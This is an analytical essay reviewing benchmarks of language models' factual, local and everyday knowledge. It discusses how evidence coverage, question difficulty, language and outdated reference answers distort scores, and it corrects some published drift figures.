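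Google's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also drafted the test's answers and graded every reply. Cheng and colleagues got the same ranking with a panel of graders from three companies, so the grading is probably fair. But Gemini also affected the choice of questions, which the panel doesn't address. A question survived only if Gemini, with search, found an answer that Wikipedia supported, and this could tilt the test a little towards subjects that Gemini handles well. Gemini models take the first two places, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as badly as Claude 4.5 Opus, so any tilt is too small to make a weak Gemini model score well.

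If the assumption about exposure holds for every question, Gemini 3 Pro's score means that it could recall about three quarters of a set of difficult facts from Wikipedia. The score doesn't show that it could recall three quarters of what people want to know, or of what there is to know about a town. If a model can't answer a question about when people in a river village set their fish traps, the fact was probably missing from its training data, and a test of recall doesn't measure such gaps. Two models with equal FACTS scores could differ greatly on such questions if one developer had collected more local newspapers, forums or recorded interviews.

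Cheng and colleagues say in their abstract that the test assesses "world knowledge". Later they describe it more narrowly, as a measure of how well models recall difficult facts that users care about and that a primary source supports. Their defence of the Wikipedia rule works for this narrower description. The rule makes a miss easier to interpret, but only by excluding every fact that Wikipedia lacks.

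### An encyclopedia written from memory

A fixed set of questions covers only what its makers thought to ask. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) tried to avoid this by letting models choose the subjects. GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, wrote an encyclopedia article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush without using search. It then wrote articles on the subjects linked in that one, and continued in the same way until there were about a million articles. Software merged duplicates, and the model removed terms too general for an encyclopedia, such as "engineer". DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 each wrote about 120,000 articles from the same starting point.

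Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, checked a sample of the articles. It split each one into up to ten claims and labelled each claim by whether the Wikipedia article on the subject supported it, contradicted it, or contained too little to decide.

In a random sample of 1,000 subjects that GPT-5-mini wrote about, 567 had a Wikipedia article. For those 567, Wikipedia supported an average of 68.4% of the model's claims and refuted 1.2%. The other 30.5% could not be checked against Wikipedia.

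Subjects become more obscure with each link away from Vannevar Bush, as the next table shows.

| Links from the start | Subjects found in Wikipedia | Supported | Refuted | Could not be checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
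| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The share of supported claims drops by 38 points, but the refuted share never exceeds 2%, so almost all of the drop is matched by a rise in claims that nobody could check.

The other models show a similar decline on less familiar subjects. Only 7.3% of the subjects appear in all three encyclopedias, and Wikipedia has articles on 94% of a sample of those. Llama's supported share was 79.1% on the shared subjects and 64.5% on a sample of its own subjects. GPT-5-mini's fell from 88.6% to 78.6%. These results fit the older findings about exposure, because subjects that three separate models all bring up are presumably widely discussed on the web. They also fit the simpler explanation that Wikipedia has longer articles on such subjects and can therefore confirm more.

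### Missing knowledge and missing evidence

The figures don't establish Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that GPT-5-mini makes no more false claims about obscure subjects than about well-known ones, and that the evidence just doesn't cover its knowledge. Wikipedia can refute a claim only if it covers the point. If the model invents the year in which a minor scientist moved to Ohio, and the scientist's article never mentions Ohio, the claim counts as uncheckable. False claims about obscure subjects would therefore tend to be classed as uncheckable, which wouldn't raise the refuted share.

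*LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, September 2026), a companion paper about the project's website, is more careful in places. It says that the uncheckable claims could be "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination" and that the evidence does not show which. If the figures are taken at face value, between 68% and 99% of GPT-5-mini's claims in the random sample are true. Six links from the start, the range is 56% to 99%.

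Even the top of those ranges depends on the labels being right. A human annotator reviewed 99 of the labels based on Wikipedia and 30 based on other sources, and agreed with roughly nine in ten of the "supported" and "insufficient" labels. Nearly all of the claims have one of those two labels, and if Wikipedia actually contradicted one in eighty of them, the refuted share would double.

The wide range also undermines a comparison in Saeed and Razniewski's abstract. They put the 68.4% next to scores of about 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and treat the 21-point gap as a sign that such exams overstate what models know. But answers that don't count as correct in LLMpedia are usually just unconfirmed, whereas on MMLU they are wrong.

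In a second check, software searched 133 selected websites for each subject, with Wikipedia and its copies blocked. It found usable pages for 311 of the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia article, and on average those pages supported 57.6% of the claims. The figure for subjects that Wikipedia covers was 68.4%, about 11 points higher, but the two figures rest on different evidence and are not directly comparable.

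The same websites had usable pages for 779 of the full 1,000 subjects and supported 56.5% of the claims about them. Of those 779 subjects, 311 have no Wikipedia article. For the other 468, the published averages imply a supported share of about 56%. So with the same kind of evidence, GPT-5-mini did no worse on subjects without a Wikipedia article than on subjects with one. For subjects with a Wikipedia article, checking the same GPT-5-mini articles against the other websites instead of Wikipedia lowered the supported share by about 12 points.

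This is the clearest sign in the project that a lower score can come from the evidence. However, GPT-5-mini chose its own subjects and claims, so it could stick to what it knew, unlike a model answering someone else's questions. The comparison also leaves out the 122 subjects for which neither Wikipedia nor the websites had anything usable. Saeed and Razniewski warn that the model can invent a subject and then write an article about it, so some of the 122 may not exist.

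An article GPT-5-mini wrote about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics shows the effect on a small scale. Of the ten claims checked, Wikipedia supported four and lacked the information to settle the other six. Other websites supported five of those six. A test based only on Wikipedia would therefore have scored the article at 40%, even though nine of the ten claims had support.

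In general, the supported share depends on two things:

supported share = (share of claims that are true) × (share of the true claims that the evidence covers)

A score of 56% could come from a model that is always right and evidence that covers 56% of the truth, or from a model that is right 56% of the time and evidence that is complete. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, and WildHallucinations has the same problem. A model that scores badly on subjects outside Wikipedia may know less about them, or the grader may have had less evidence to check against.

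SimpleQA and FACTS avoid the problem by asking only about facts that somebody has published and checked. LLMpedia covers more, with 43% of its subjects outside Wikipedia, but that figure may make its reach seem wider than it is. The 133 websites used for its second check include other encyclopedias, government sites, academic publishers and news agencies, so the check still relies largely on institutions. The model also wrote only about subjects it had classified as fit for an encyclopedia. That step would probably have excluded how long to soak chickpeas, and even if it hadn't, those sites might have had no page to check the answer against.

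## Tests of local and everyday knowledge

Several teams have tried to widen the coverage of older tests by asking about more places, but this doesn't necessarily add new kinds of facts. For example, SimpleQA's 117 founding dates of Colombian municipalities add a country to the test but are still institutional knowledge. A test could also stay in one country and ask about everyday cooking and conversation instead of facts from official records.

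| | Known in many places | Known mainly in one place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institutional | The year Paris last hosted the Olympics | The year Sonsón was founded |
| Everyday | Why cooks soak dried chickpeas | What people in Sonsón call their market |

Separating institutional facts from household habits matters because the remedies differ. A model that does badly on institutional facts about Slovakia may need more Slovak text, which is plentiful, but one that does badly on household habits may lack facts that nobody has written down.

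### New places, same encyclopedias

CUS-QA takes its questions from the Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian Wikipedias. Its 26 question writers were all students living in the Czech Republic. Libovický and colleagues suggested that at least about 10,000 people should know each fact, but let the writers judge this themselves. The researchers then checked every question and threw out 22%, including some that were too obscure and some about facts known worldwide.

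A language model sorted the questions by topic. Geography is the largest group of text questions for all three countries, with 39% of the Czech, 42% of the Slovak and 32% of the Ukrainian questions. Culture accounts for 19% to 27% and history for 12% to 26%. In at least 85% of cases, the question or its answer names a location. There is no category for food, housework or daily routine, so any such questions would have to be under culture or "other", and "other" accounts for only 3% to 6%.

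The table gives the percentage of text questions that models answered correctly in the local language. The retrieval experiment used a separate half of the questions, so its scores have their own baseline.

| Model and setting | Czech | Slovak | Ukrainian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, from memory | 83.1 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, from memory | 78.0 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, from memory | 60.0 | 47.7 | 52.2 |
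| Llama 3.3 70B, other half, from memory | 57.5 | 43.8 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, other half, with retrieval | 65.9 | 76.9 | 58.7 |
| Mistral 7B, other half, from memory | 22.6 | 13.6 | 21.8 |
| Mistral 7B, other half, with retrieval | 50.4 | 71.2 | 46.0 |

Llama 3.3 70B was the best open model on these questions. It also graded all the answers, apparently with little bias towards its own. On the second half of the Czech questions, human raters accepted 58.7% of Llama's answers and Llama accepted 57.4%.

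For retrieval, software searched the local Wikipedia and gave the model the three most relevant passages. With these passages, the Slovak questions went from the hardest for Llama to the easiest. Libovický and colleagues think the right passage was easier to find because the Slovak Wikipedia is small and its articles are short. A model with a low closed-book score on a place can therefore score high once it has documents. Even with retrieval, Llama missed 23% of the Slovak questions, although Wikipedia had every answer.

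A separate set of questions is about photographs, such as which Slovak cave or Czech singer is in the picture. GPT-5 got between 37% and 47% of these right. Recognising a singer is closer to everyday knowledge, but some models often refused to identify faces, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the knowledge.

In *WikiOriginQA*, Haneda, Kishinami and colleagues (2026) tried to build local tests without local writers. They compared the creation dates of articles across 342 language editions of Wikipedia and assumed that a subject belongs to the culture whose edition covered it first. GPT-5 then wrote a question about each sampled article, with the article's title as the answer, and translated it into English. After strict filtering, 623 questions remained, covering eight languages and English.

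GPT-5 correctly answered 65% of the questions that originated in English Wikipedia, compared with 41% for Afrikaans, 27% for Japanese, 20% for Ukrainian and 12% for Georgian. It also seemed to do better when English Wikipedia had later added an article on the subject. It correctly answered about half of the 19 Japanese questions with an English article and, going by the published figures, about a fifth of the other 89.

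Strict grading exaggerates the gap between English and Japanese. The software accepted only exact matches, and a manual check found that 14 of GPT-5's 79 "wrong" Japanese answers were right, often with a different romanised spelling. Counting them would raise its Japanese score from 27% to 40%. The English answers were not checked in the same way, but romanisation is less of a problem in English.

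The creation date is also a rough guide to origin. In a manual check, 96 of the 108 Japanese items came from Japan, but the Ukrainian items include a protein, the Pashto items include Luxembourg, and the English items include an Indigenous people of Mexico. Haneda and colleagues warn that subjects with an English article may simply be easier. The result fits the earlier evidence that models answer more accurately about subjects that many documents mention, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having an English article.

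### Thirteen French regions

Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026) built *CARTE* to test knowledge of places within France. They selected French documents from institutional repositories and had Gemini 3 Flash write multiple-choice questions from them. Two volunteers reviewed a quarter of the 4,354 candidates, and Claude Opus 5 screened the rest using the volunteers' verdicts as examples. Volunteers also rechecked 190 questions that fewer than a tenth of the open models had answered correctly, and removed 41 of them. The final 3,132 questions cover 12 topics and the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica. An easy question asks which forest in Brittany is linked in legend to Merlin's tomb (Brocéliande). A harder one asks which industry was overrepresented among mid-sized companies around Oyonnax in 2011 (plastics).

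The best of the 32 open models, the French Luciole-23B, got 75.6% right. Gemini 3.8 Flash got about 95%, though it may have benefited from questions that an earlier Gemini model wrote.

CARTE also has 141 questions about France as a whole. They share the language, answer format and type of source with the regional questions, so comparing the two isolates the effect of place unusually well. Thirty of the 32 open models scored higher on the national questions than on the full set, and the two exceptions scored close to chance. Luciole-23B got 88.7%, about 13 points above its overall score. Based on Luciole's published topic scores, the different mix of topics in the national questions would account for only about 2 of those points. Most of the difference probably arises because more people write about national facts than about regional ones.

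The topic scores give less support to the idea that official facts are easy. Luciole did best on institutions and governance (86.4%) and worst on demography (64.2%), although both topics consist largely of institutional knowledge. The open models as a group show a similar pattern. Many documents probably explain what a regional council does, while a population figure for one region in one year may appear in a single table.

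A subset called CARTE-LV comes closer to comparing kinds of knowledge. Its 220 questions are about how people in different regions speak, and each includes a short scene from a café, market or family. Regional speech is mostly everyday knowledge, although here Gemini took it from published documents. The subset has the same format as the rest of CARTE and went through the same review. On average, the 32 open models scored about 2 points higher on it than on the full benchmark.

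With so few questions, 2 points is not a reliable advantage, and the questions may differ in difficulty because a separate prompt produced them. But there is no sign that models do much worse on everyday knowledge that somebody has documented. This suggests that the amount written about a fact may matter more than whether it is official or everyday. CARTE-LV can't measure knowledge of habits that nobody has described in print.

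### Official numbers about American counties

If models were good at answering questions about institutional facts in general, they should do well on census figures. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tests knowledge of these figures alongside local news and online discussion, with 14,782 questions covering 526 US counties.

| Source | Questions | What they ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
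| Census and similar official data | 6,120 | 34 indicators for each of 180 counties |
| Reddit forums for particular places | 4,000 | Local events, services and concerns |
| Local news | 4,662 | Government, civic life and events |

OpenAI's o3 wrote the Reddit and news questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest on questions with non-numerical answers, at 56.8%. GPT-4.1 with web search scored highest on numerical questions, at 15.5%. Without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on both, with 52.5% and 12.8%.

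This result counts against any simple rule that models know institutional facts best. However, the two scores also differ in answer format, and the formats were graded differently. A numerical answer had to be within 2% of the official value, so if 40,000 people in a county voted in 2020, "about 42,000" was marked wrong, even though most people would find it useful. For the other questions, a language model graded the answers, with instructions to accept small differences in wording and consider partial credit.

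The choice of indicators makes the test harder still. One is the number of mining businesses without employees per 1,000 residents in 2018, and another is the percentage of cropland that farmers fertilised. Hardly anyone who lives in a county would know these figures either. Such a figure may exist only in a spreadsheet, whereas a town's founding year may appear on a sign, in a guidebook and in several encyclopedias.

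Gao and colleagues don't give accuracy by source, so we can't tell whether Reddit questions were harder than news questions. Half of the census questions compare two counties instead of asking for a number, and these appear to count as non-numerical. If so, they make up about a quarter of the non-numerical questions. A model that guessed which of two counties has the higher unemployment rate would be right about half the time, which could raise the 56.8% a little.

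LocalBench's Reddit questions aren't a good sample of everyday knowledge, because the prompt for o3 filtered out much of what makes Reddit different from more formal sources. It required each question to have exactly one correct, verifiable answer and excluded questions about which businesses people like or what residents want. It gave "What city program was in contract phase in March 2024 in Broomfield, Colorado?" as a good example. People may have discussed this on Reddit, but it's still a fact about what an institution did.

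Search had mixed effects. It lowered GPT-4.1's non-numerical score from 47.0% to 35.6%. Gao and colleagues report that it raised Gemini's by 13.6 points, but this matches the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.3 points. These are 2025 models, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models search for local facts.

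### Quiz questions about popular culture

In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) built a test, TriviaRoomQA, from questions that volunteers had written for human players on a French quiz site. It has 8,640 four-option questions in French, with 30 on each of 288 topics, spread over three levels of difficulty. Of the French questions, 3,300 also exist in five other languages.

The study tested 30 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy for some of the 24 categories, where guessing would give 25%.

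| Category | Average accuracy | Number of topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History | 69% | 6 |
| Geography | 63% | 8 |
| Sport | 52% | 21 |
| News | 50% | 32 |
| Films | 49% | 36 |
| Food | 47% | 16 |
| Nature | 47% | 5 |
| Music | 46% | 7 |

Mosolova and Seddah conclude that models do well on encyclopedic subjects and poorly on everyday popular culture. All 30 models gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four correctly identified what was on the pin that Katniss receives in *The Hunger Games*.

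The 23-point gap between history and music is probably real for these questions, since they all use the same format and language. But the explanation doesn't fit every category. Nature is about as hard as music, and "animals of all kinds" is one of the six hardest topics, although encyclopedias cover animals thoroughly. With only six history topics and seven music topics, a different choice of topics could change the gap considerably.

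Mosolova and Seddah also use "everyday" broadly, to include films, songs, celebrities and events that people come across in the media. Much of this is institutional knowledge about popular subjects, like the air date of a television episode. Even the food questions are often about commercial products, such as which cheese comes in red wax (Babybel) or what colour the label on a Belgian beer is. All 30 models got the beer question wrong.

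A small experiment suggests that most of the answers are on the web. With a search tool, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 47% to 79% and Llama 3.1 8B from 51% to 63%. TriviaRoomQA therefore mainly tests whether models remember less prominent published facts, and tests little of what people know but never publish.

The team also compared the models with five French-speaking colleagues. The models did better than the people on six topics, including Alan Turing and city nicknames, and worse on six others, including French cheeses and the comedian Jean-Marie Bigard. However, Mosolova and Seddah had picked these as the models' six best and six worst topics, so this reversal was likely. Some of the worst topics are also local, which gives French speakers an advantage. More interestingly, the models scored close to chance on their worst topics even at beginner level, while people gradually got worse as the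 questions got harder.

### Asking the people who live there

*BLEnD* (2024) introduced a test about daily life in 16 countries and regions and 13 languages, with questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. People from each place supplied the answers, so the test doesn't need an encyclopedia for them. This is close to the comparison of several accounts that Ziko van Dijk wanted in the dispute over oral citations. A question about habits can have several accepted answers, which allows for differences within a country.

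When the test came out, models often did badly on questions that required them to write a short answer. Scores on the Hausa questions, which are about northern Nigeria, ranged from 5% to 46%. The most recent results are for the multiple-choice version. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026) describes a research competition in which teams entered their own systems. It also gives baseline scores for two ordinary models.

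| Place | GUIR (top team) | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 99.2 | 96.8 | 96.2 |
| United States | 98.6 | 95.2 | 92.7 |
| Greece | 98.4 | 92.2 | 93.9 |
| Assam (India) | 99.5 | 83.4 | 73.6 |
| Azerbaijan | 98.9 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| Ethiopia | 96.5 | 77.2 | 68.0 |

GPT-4.1 scored almost 20 points lower on Ethiopia than on the United Kingdom, so its everyday knowledge is also uneven across countries. But its British and American scores were very high, so at least in this format, it has no general difficulty with everyday life in places that people write about a lot.

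GUIR averaged 98.5%, nearly closing the gap between places. This doesn't show that the problem is solved, because the questions come from the first version of BLEnD, which had been public since 2024. A team could have used the published answers in training or retrieval, and a model's ordinary training data may include them too. Multiple choice also lets a system rule out wrong options, so its score is a poor measure of how often it would give the right answer without options to choose from.

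For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) also gathered questions locally, 500 for each of 31 languages, but the writers worked from popular pages in that language's Wikipedia. All three tests vary their questions by place, but MultiLoKo, like CUS-QA, mostly keeps to facts that an encyclopedia covers, while BLEnD keeps to everyday life.

MultiLoKo includes human translations of its local questions into English and of its English questions into the other 30 languages. Researchers can therefore test a model in Czech, for example, with questions first written in Czech or with questions translated from English. None of the 11 models did well, and for the best of them the choice between local and translated questions could change the score by more than 20 points. It also changed which languages looked hardest. Even if every translation is perfect, a multilingual test translated from English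 can badly misrepresent how well a model serves speakers of another language.

The difference between BLEnD and MultiLoKo scores doesn't measure the effect of building a test from Wikipedia, because the scores involve different models, subjects and levels of difficulty, and BLEnD's newest scores are for multiple-choice questions. Both tests show large differences between places or languages, but neither shows whether a model knows more about a country's official facts than about its daily life.

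### What a fair comparison needs

To measure how the kind of knowledge affects scores, a test would have to ask equally difficult questions about official and everyday facts, in the same language and with the same answer format. Results from existing tests show how much each condition matters.

The difficulty of the questions can affect scores more than anything else. GPT-5 answered questions in English from the Slovak Wikipedia in both CUS-QA and WikiOriginQA, and got 70% right in CUS-QA but 29% in WikiOriginQA. For Ukrainian, it got 72% and 20%. CUS-QA covers things that thousands of local people should know, whereas WikiOriginQA samples articles without regard to fame. One of its Slovak-origin subjects is an Olympic equestrian champion from the 5th century BC. WikiOriginQA also has only 45 Slovak and 41 Ukrainian questions and grades more strictly, but those differences can hardly explain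 gaps of 40 to 50 points.

Comparisons between places have the same problem. In TriviaRoomQA, the European models averaged 57% on questions related to Africa and 52% on those related to Europe. This doesn't mean that they know Africa better, since the African questions include well-known subjects such as ancient Egypt, while the European ones include French cheeses and Belgian beers.

Scores also depend on the form of the answer. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 95% of BLEnD's multiple-choice questions about the United States, 47% of LocalBench's non-numerical questions about American counties, and 6% of the numerical ones. Part of the gap arises because the questions differ in subject, from national habits to county affairs, but part depends on whether the model must pick an option, write a phrase or give a precise number.

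Models can recall a fact in one language but fail to recall it in another. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered 57.5% of CUS-QA's Czech questions in Czech and 56.2% in English, but 30.0% in Ukrainian. Language also affected results in Yandex's Russian tests, which is another reason to keep the test language fixed.

| Comparison | What it keeps the same | What still differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National and regional questions in CARTE | Language, format, type of source | How widely known the facts are, topics |
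| Regional speech and the full set in CARTE | Language, format, review | Question-writing prompt, difficulty |
| Local and translated questions in MultiLoKo | Language tested, number of questions | Subjects, difficulty |
| Places in BLEnD's multiple-choice test | Everyday subjects, format | How much people have written about each place |
| Categories in TriviaRoomQA | Language, format, mix of difficulty levels | Fame of the subjects, kind of fact within a category |
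| Numerical and other questions in LocalBench | Language, focus on counties | Format, grading, source, difficulty |

These tests give stronger evidence about the effect of place than about the effect of the kind of fact. CARTE's national questions and MultiLoKo's translations each keep enough fixed to show that the place a question comes from can change a score by 10 or 20 points. CARTE's regional-speech questions come closest to a fair comparison between kinds of fact, and they show no clear disadvantage for everyday knowledge. TriviaRoomQA shows a disadvantage for popular culture, which is not the same as everyday knowledge. LocalBench shows that some official facts are extremely hard, but mainly when the answer is an exact, obscure number.

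A better study could use pairs of questions about the same town. One question might ask for the official name of a bridge and the other for the name people use in conversation. The researchers would first ask a sample of residents both questions and keep only the pairs where about as many residents could answer one question as the other. They would then ask the model both questions in the same language and accept a short name as the answer to each. The work of CUS-QA's writers and BLEnD's local participants shows that teams can collect both kinds of question, but neither project measured what share of residents knew each fact.

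## When the reference answers go out of date

Even a well-matched pair of questions about the same town stays fair only while both reference answers are correct. If the town council renames a bridge, the correct answer to a question about its official name changes that day, but the test still has the old one.

### Four dates

Whether a model gets a fair mark depends on four dates:

- the date of the snapshot, which fixes the reference answer
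- the model's knowledge cutoff, which limits what it can recall
- the day of the test
- the date the question is about

Most people leave the last of these dates unstated. The question "Who is the president of the United States?" is about the day it is asked. If the office changes hands between any of the four dates, the reference answer, the model's answer and the true answer may differ.

*Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models* (Dumitru, V and colleagues, 2025) uses 881 questions about politicians, made from infoboxes, the boxes of key facts beside Wikipedia articles. One question asks for all the political positions Joe Biden has held "to this day", and its reference answer lists him as president from 2021 to 2024. If an infobox gives no end year, the software treats the person as still in office. Biden left office in January 2025,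 so the reference answer is now out of date.

Suppose a test-maker takes the simpler question about the current president from an April 2024 snapshot, and somebody runs the test in December 2026. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives GPT-4o's cutoff as October 2023. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's as 30 April 2026. The table shows what we would expect each model to answer from memory, and what would happen if the test-maker switched to a new snapshot.

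| Snapshot | Reference answer | Model | Expected answer | Mark | True in December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | Joe Biden | GPT-4o | Joe Biden | Right | No |
| April 2024 | Joe Biden | GPT-6 Astra | Donald Trump | Wrong | Yes |
| December 2026 | Donald Trump | GPT-4o | Joe Biden | Wrong | No |
| December 2026 | Donald Trump | GPT-6 Astra | Donald Trump | Right | Yes |

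With the old snapshot, GPT-6 Astra loses a point for a correct answer and GPT-4o gains one for an outdated answer. The undeserved point is harder to notice, because people who check a test's results mostly look at the answers marked wrong. With the new snapshot, both marks are accurate, but GPT-4o's error isn't a failure of recall, since its training data ended a year before the election.

Adding a date to the question solves the problem. The answer to "Who was president of the United States in June 2022?" is Joe Biden in every row.

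### Facts that expire

Institutional knowledge includes both the most durable facts in these tests and many of the least durable. A town's founding year or a poet's birthplace changes only if somebody finds a mistake, while the name of a mayor, a population figure or a sprint record can change with the next election, census or race. Organisations regularly publish updates to the facts that change, which makes them easy to cite but also makes earlier answers out of date.

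To measure how common changeable answers are, Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, had people label about 9,000 questions by whether the answer changes over time. The questions came from four older sets and were all answerable from Wikipedia. The shares below are from the training portion of the data.

| Source of the questions | Answer changes over time |
| --- | --- |
| Natural Questions, answer in a table | 42% |
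| WebQuestions | 30% |
| TyDi QA, English part | 24% |
| MS MARCO | 14% |
| Natural Questions, answer only in a paragraph | 11% |

The gap between tables and paragraphs fits the point about institutional knowledge, since Wikipedia puts season counts, league records and lists of officeholders in tables. Zhang and Choi estimate that around 15% of questions in Natural Questions as a whole have answers that depend on when they are asked. Their more widely quoted figure of 16.5% also includes questions whose answers depend on where the person asking lives.

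Zhang and Choi also looked at how long the previous answer to each question had lasted, and many had lasted about a year. Of 476 test questions with dated answers, 209 (44%) had a new answer by February 2021 that wasn't yet true in 2018. The rate would be lower for Natural Questions as a whole, because Zhang and Choi deliberately included extra questions with answers in tables. But it suggests that a large share of the answers to changeable questions can go out of date within three years.

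The problem mainly affects the older sets, since SimpleQA and FACTS exclude facts that are likely to change.

### Five tests in July 2025

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, October 2025) is the most direct measurement of outdated answers so far. It covers TriviaQA, BoolQ, Natural Questions, TruthfulQA (which is about common misconceptions) and SelfAware. SelfAware came out in 2023 but takes questions from older sets, including SQuAD and TriviaQA.

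In the study, the language model Qwen2.5-14B first picked out the time-sensitive questions. Software then searched the web on 18 and 19 July 2025 for the current answer to each one. Finally, eight models released between July 2023 and September 2024 answered the questions, and a language model judged which answers stated the same fact.

Jiang and colleagues then calculated two rates:

Dataset Drift Score = (time-sensitive questions whose reference answer differs from the current answer) ÷ (all time-sensitive questions)

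Evaluation Misleading Rate = (time-sensitive questions where the model gives the current answer and the reference answer differs) ÷ (all time-sensitive questions)

One question in SelfAware, for example, is which country is the world's most populous, and the reference answer is China. By 2025 the correct answer was India, so the question adds to the drift score, but it adds to a model's misleading rate only if that model answers India.

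The published drift scores are 24.19% for Natural Questions, 28.26% for SelfAware, 36.88% for TruthfulQA, 37.05% for TriviaQA and 63.78% for BoolQ. The misleading rates range from 7.56% for Llama 3.1 8B on BoolQ to 24.06% for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions.

### Two drift scores that don't add up

The highest and lowest drift scores are the ones most likely to be quoted, and both conflict with the study's other results. GPT-4o-mini's results on BoolQ show why:

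- It gave the current answer to 77.78% of the time-sensitive questions.
- It gave the reference answer to 73.33%.
- Its misleading rate was 17.11%, so in 17.11% of cases it gave the current answer and the reference answer was different.

Subtracting 17.11 from 77.78 leaves 60.67% of questions where GPT-4o-mini's reply matched both the current answer and the reference answer. The two answers must agree on those questions, so at least 60.67% of BoolQ's reference answers were still current. At most 39.33% can have been outdated, which makes the published figure of 63.78% impossible.

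The same results also give a minimum for BoolQ's true drift score. GPT-4o-mini gave the reference answer but not the current one in 12.66% of cases (73.33 − 60.67), and the current answer but not the reference one in 17.11%, for a total of 29.77%. On this evidence, the true score is therefore between about 30% and 39%, or about 30% if every answer was a plain yes or no.

For Natural Questions, by contrast, the published figure of 24.19% is too low. GPT-4o-mini's results imply that at least 35% of the time-sensitive reference answers were outdated.

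The cause is probably a copying mistake. Qwen2.5-14B's percentages of current answers on BoolQ and Natural Questions are also 63.78 and 24.19. The drift scores for the other three tests fit the models' results to within about a point.

This correction moves BoolQ from the most outdated of the five tests to one of the least, which is easier to believe. BoolQ and Natural Questions both began as Google searches and came out in 2019, so age can't explain why one would be far more outdated than the other. A yes-or-no answer also stays correct through many changes. For example, a television series getting a sixth season changes the answer to "how many seasons are there" but not to "is there a season three".

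### How current the "current" answers were

The drift scores also depend on whether the web search found the right answers. Human reviewers accepted 94 of 105 sampled answers (89.52%). If the other 11 were wrong, about one in ten "current" answers is wrong, and most of these errors would differ from the reference answer and count as drift. On BoolQ, such errors could account for up to a third of the corrected 30%.

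Other flaws would make the drift look too small. The software's instructions allowed it to stop searching once it had a reasonable answer, even if the data was "not the most recent". If an old search result matches an outdated reference answer, the change goes undetected. The selection step also included too many questions. In a check on 150 questions, it found every time-sensitive one, but the published accuracy scores imply that about one in six of those it picked wasn't time-sensitive. Including questions whose answers can't change lowers the measured rate of drift. Nobody has measured how far these errors cancel out.

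Jiang and colleagues point to the relatively high misleading rates of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B and suggest that outdated answers affect newer models more. Release dates don't support this well, since Llama 3.1 8B came out in the same month as GPT-4o-mini but had less than half its misleading rate on Natural Questions (11.40% against 24.06%).

Both models had also helped to produce the current answers. GPT-4o-mini extracted answers from the search results, and Qwen2.5-14B decided whether the evidence was sufficient. If the evidence was vague, GPT-4o-mini may have extracted the answer it would have given without it. It would then give the same answer when tested, and the study would count the match as up-to-date knowledge.

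It is hard to say how much this matters, because GPT-4o-mini may simply have known more than the other models. It also matched the old reference answers, which it had no part in writing, more often than any other model on four of the five tests. A rerun with different models in the search software would settle the question.

### From time-sensitive questions to whole scores

The drift score covers only time-sensitive questions, which make up 13.76% of BoolQ. So even if the score of 64% were right, it would not mean that 64% of all BoolQ answers are outdated. With a drift score of 30% to 39%, about 4% to 5% of the whole test is outdated.

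The effect on a model's overall score follows from the same multiplication:

points lost = (share of questions that are time-sensitive) × (misleading rate)

For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, this is 10.19% × 24.06%, or about 2.5 points. The next table repeats the calculation for all five tests, with question counts calculated from the published percentages. The last column gives the net loss, after subtracting the points GPT-4o-mini gained by giving outdated answers that matched the reference answers.

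| Test | All questions | Time-sensitive | Current answers marked wrong | Points lost | Net loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 251 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 450 | 77 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Natural Questions | 7,830 | 798 | 192 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| SelfAware | 2,475 | 276 | 61 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 160 | 37 | 4.5 | 3.1 |

GPT-4o-mini had the highest misleading rate on every test except SelfAware, where Qwen2.5-14B's was slightly higher, so most models lost less than GPT-4o-mini did. The effect is negligible on TriviaQA.

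Outdated reference answers raised some models' scores. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 8B gained about 1.7 points overall because it gave the outdated answer more often than the current one. Correcting the reference answers would raise GPT-4o-mini's published score by 0.6 points and lower Llama's by 1.7, changing the gap between them by 2.3 points. A change of this size is too small to matter when comparing a weak model with a strong one, but it could change the order of two models with similar scores.

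These figures are for models from 2023 and 2024. A model with a 2026 cutoff should give the current answer more often, so it would probably lose more points on the same tests.

### BoolQ's supplied passages

BoolQ is a reading test in which each question comes with a passage from Wikipedia. For the results above, the models saw only the question. When Jiang and colleagues included the passages, seven of the eight models moved towards the old reference answers.

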